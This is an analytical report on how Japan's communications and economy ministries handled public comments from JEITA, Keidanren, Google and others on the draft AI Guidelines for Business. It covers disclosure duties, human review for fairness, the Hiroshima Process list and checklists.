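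JEITA, Google and Keidanren share the entry on this duty, which contains three requests. One is to delete the sentence. Another is to keep it but replace "make known" with the transparency principle's wording about providing information within a reasonable range. The third is to apply the same limit to the contact point for queries. Google probably wrote the third, because Google introduces its proposed amendments with similar phrases elsewhere in MIC and METI's response table. JEITA and Keidanren may therefore have disagreed about whether to delete the sentence or soften it, but the ministries do not show which of them made which request.

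The ministries kept the duty but softened it by changing the end of the sentence so that users "provide information within a reasonable range". They added the same limit to the contact point. This was a sensible correction, because the draft's separate transparency duties were stricter for users than for the companies that knew more about the system. Developers and providers had to be ready to explain certain things to stakeholders, while users had to announce their results without being asked.

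However, the new wording leaves companies to judge what is reasonable. The Japan Intellectual Property Association had asked the ministries to explain a similar phrase, "social reasonableness", for companies that know little about privacy or trade secrets. The ministries only took note of the request.

The change matters less to people whom a company assesses with AI, because the ministries had written a separate duty to them. Under the December draft, a company that based its evaluation of a particular person or group on AI output should tell them it was using AI and, where necessary and reasonable, let them ask for a human decision. No entry lists JEITA as asking to weaken this duty.

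### Fixed lists and examples

JEITA and Keidanren also asked for a change to the transparency principle, which applies to all three roles. The ministries had listed the information that companies should give to relevant stakeholders:

- the fact that they use AI
- how they collected and labelled the data
- how they trained and evaluated the model
- which model the system is based on
- what the system can and cannot do, and how to use it properly
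- which laws apply where its recipients and users are

The two associations wanted the ministries to mark these items as examples, because the right information differs from case to case. The ministries agreed to amend the passage but did not include the new wording in their reply.

A fixed list would have been awkward for many companies. For instance, a small firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model may not know how that company labelled its data. The ministries had already partly allowed for this by asking only for information that was necessary and technically possible to provide. They had also ruled out any duty to disclose algorithms or source code, and put "for example" before the corresponding lists for developers and providers. JEITA and Keidanren were therefore mostly asking the ministries to be consistent.

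Some other commenters wanted more disclosure. One entry groups comments from two broadcasters (CBC Television and Chubu-Nippon Broadcasting), a film industry body, a research firm and individuals. One of these comments was that developers and providers should, in principle, disclose what data they collected, how they collected it and which models they trained on it. Another was that tracing the origin of data is very important for protecting rights holders. The ministries answered that what a company can and should disclose depends on the model and the service.

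A list of examples is less useful than a fixed list to an artist who wants to know whether a company trained AI on their work, since the company can more easily argue that an item doesn't fit its case. But even a fixed list would have given the artist only limited help, because it covered how data was collected, not the individual works.

The ministries also asked companies to disclose more. After a comment from an individual, they asked companies to state the extent to which they use AI, in addition to the fact that they use it. After another comment, they asked companies to describe a system's risks as well as its advantages.

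JEITA made a similar request by itself about the AI supply chain. The section on AI governance listed issues that involve several companies, such as understanding risks, improving quality and teaching users about AI. It also listed points that companies may need to settle with each other, such as who has rights to the training data and the finished model. JEITA asked the ministries to make clear that these were examples, and they added "examples of" before both lists.

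This changed very little, because both lists already ended with "etc." It might help in a contract negotiation, where one side could otherwise argue that only rights to data and models needed to be settled. The ministries also widened the second list to include data that companies feed into a finished system, which JEITA had not asked for. They used the same new phrase in the preface, after an individual asked what "training data, etc." meant there.

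### When should a person check the AI?

JEITA had less success on the use of human judgement. The ministries had asked companies to consider involving human judgement, instead of leaving decisions to AI alone, to keep AI output fair. The entry on this sentence covers comments from JEITA, Keidanren, Microsoft Japan and the software company SAS Institute Japan. Commenters worried that companies would think they always needed a person, and one suggested adding "at an appropriate time". Another comment was that companies should first ask whether AI is suitable for the task.

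The ministries kept their sentence and refused to weaken companies' duty to consider whether human judgement is necessary. But they replied that what companies do about it depends on the system and its use, so they agreed with JEITA that a person need not always take part.

MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (2024) gives two examples that help explain why this matters. In the first, a manufacturer uses image recognition to find defects in industrial parts, replacing visual inspection that took a lot of labour. Very few of the parts are defective. If the system rejects a good part, the manufacturer loses some money, but nobody suffers discrimination. If it misses a defective part, someone might get hurt, but that is a safety problem rather than a fairness problem. Having a person check every part again would cancel most of the savings. The manufacturer can consider whether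 the fairness principle calls for human judgement here and quickly decide that it doesn't.

In the second example, a corporate group uses AI to help its recruitment departments, including those of foreign subsidiaries, screen job applicants. The group trained the model on past applications and its own hiring decisions. If recruiters had unfairly favoured some applicants, the model could learn to do the same. A rejected applicant would find this very difficult to detect, and so might the company, since the model's choices would resemble its own past decisions. A person who knows about the risk and examines the applications independently could do much to counter this bias.

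The AI Governance Association and the Japan Association of New Economy had proposed that companies consider human judgement only when they see reason to doubt that the output is fair. They pointed out that companies commonly let AI alone choose the audience for an advertisement, and that this is not necessarily unfair. Their rule would work well for the manufacturer, but a recruiter who had not noticed the bias would have no reason to look for it. The ministries' version is better in this respect because every company has to consider whether human judgement is needed, including those that see no problem. Considering this also takes much less work than having a person check every decision.

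JEITA's concern was still reasonable. A cautious company could treat "consider" as "do" and pay for checks that achieve little. Human review can also fail because people tend to trust automated systems too much. For example, a recruiter who sees the AI's recommendation first may simply agree with it. The ministries warn about this problem, known as automation bias, elsewhere in the draft.

The ministries could have met JEITA's concern without dropping the duty to consider by adding to the guidelines that human judgement is not necessary in every case, as their reply implies. Instead, they put the explanation in the response table, which far fewer companies are likely to read than the guidelines.

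### The list from the Hiroshima Process

Only JEITA asked the ministries to rearrange the list of twelve items for advanced AI systems. The ministries had sorted developers' ordinary duties by stage: data preparation and training, development, and the period after development. JEITA wanted the advanced-AI list sorted the same way. It understood that the list came from the Hiroshima Process, but thought two different arrangements would be hard to follow. The ministries took note of the request and left the order unchanged.

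The ministries explained why they kept the list's wording in reply to a different group of commenters (the AI Governance Association, Mitsubishi Electric and individuals). One of these commenters objected that the word "comply" suggested a legal obligation, while the G7 had only called for commitment. The ministries answered that they were quoting the Japanese translation of the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct. They probably rejected JEITA's request for the same reason, although JEITA wanted to change the order rather than the words.

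The code of conduct is a G7 document from October 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. The twelve items come from a separate set of principles for everyone involved with AI, which G7 ministers adopted that December. In the draft, the ministries expected developers of advanced AI to follow both, and listed the code's additional points under the matching numbers in the part for developers. Under the first item, for example, developers should record how they reduce risks and update that record regularly. Under the second, the ministries encouraged them to consider rewards for people who responsibly report weaknesses.

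Keeping the G7's order helps companies that work in several countries compare the Japanese guidelines with the original documents. Sorting the list by stage would also have been difficult. The first item covers development and testing before release, and the second covers the period after release, but the sixth, on security, applies throughout a system's life. The items on safety research and on using AI against problems such as the climate crisis do not belong to any one stage. A short table matching the items to stages would have given JEITA's readers most of what they needed without changing the G7 text.

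The ministries were more willing to change their own introduction to the list, which said that some of the first eleven items applied only to AI developers. Google asked them to specify developers of advanced AI systems, and they agreed to amend the sentence.

### References, competition and checklists

JEITA alone also asked for a footnote on fairness that would cite the fourth edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, had issued that edition in December 2023. The ministries replied that they already referred to the guideline, mainly in the appendix.

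The footnote would have helped people who read only the main text, where fairness remains rather abstract. The AI Governance Association had asked for examples of what counts as fair. It warned that without practical experience, fairness could become an empty idea, or companies could end up with more models too poor to use.

JEITA is also named in an entry on fair competition, along with Google, Keidanren, the Asia Internet Coalition Japan (an industry group) and individuals. One comment in the entry is that competition law already covers the subject, so including it in guidelines for companies could cause confusion. That comment probably came from Google and the coalition, because they make the same argument in almost the same words in two other entries that do not name JEITA.

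The other comment, which JEITA may have written, is that the ministries should mention fair evaluation by algorithms if they were also thinking of companies using algorithms to manipulate rankings. The ministries replied that they had not specifically meant this. They wanted companies to help maintain fair competition so that new businesses and services could develop. They had given this principle only one sentence in the draft, with no list of actions and no extra duties for any role, so a company would still struggle to work out how to follow it.

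The last of these requests concerned a checklist that the ministries had promised but not yet published. The entry lists JEITA alongside the AI company Chowa Giken and individuals. One commenter wanted only a few items for each process. Another asked the ministries to stress that companies should first understand the guidelines and then write a checklist to suit their own business, because they might otherwise think that completing the official one was enough.

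The ministries replied only by pointing to the finished checklist. In the draft appendix, they had already advised companies to adapt the checklist, and MIC repeated this advice in the English edition of December 2024. The advice covers half of the second comment, but it does not include a warning that a company can tick every box and still overlook a serious risk.

### Which role benefited most?

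AI users gained the most from JEITA's requests, although they already had the fewest duties. The "reasonable range" limit on sharing results applies specifically to them, while the changes to the lists help all three roles. Users still have to check the output and take responsibility for how they use it, which fits the view of shared responsibility JEITA and its members adopted in December 2023.

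JEITA does not appear in any entry on the separate parts for developers and providers. Some of its members asked for changes to those parts on their own. Mitsubishi Electric, for example, objected to a duty on providers to look for privacy violations after delivering a system, because a customer might want to keep its use of the system secret. The ministries changed the sentence so that providers deal with violations when they become aware of them. JEITA's members may have found it easier to agree on a position about users, since almost any of them could be one, but JEITA did not explain its choice.

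The ministries kept the basic division of duties in later editions. The version 1.01 appendix has the same headings for each role as the December 2023 draft. MIC also explains there that a company that receives a system as its own asset is responsible for running it, as the AI user. If the company only receives a service, the provider is responsible.

Developers, providers and users still have separate parts in version 1.2, and the visible changes are in the appendix. In MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025), the section on advanced AI is called "matters to comply with" when developing such systems. In MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), the section is named after the Hiroshima code of conduct, so its heading no longer includes "comply", which one commenter had found too close to law. The ministries also added worksheets to the checklist in version 1.2.
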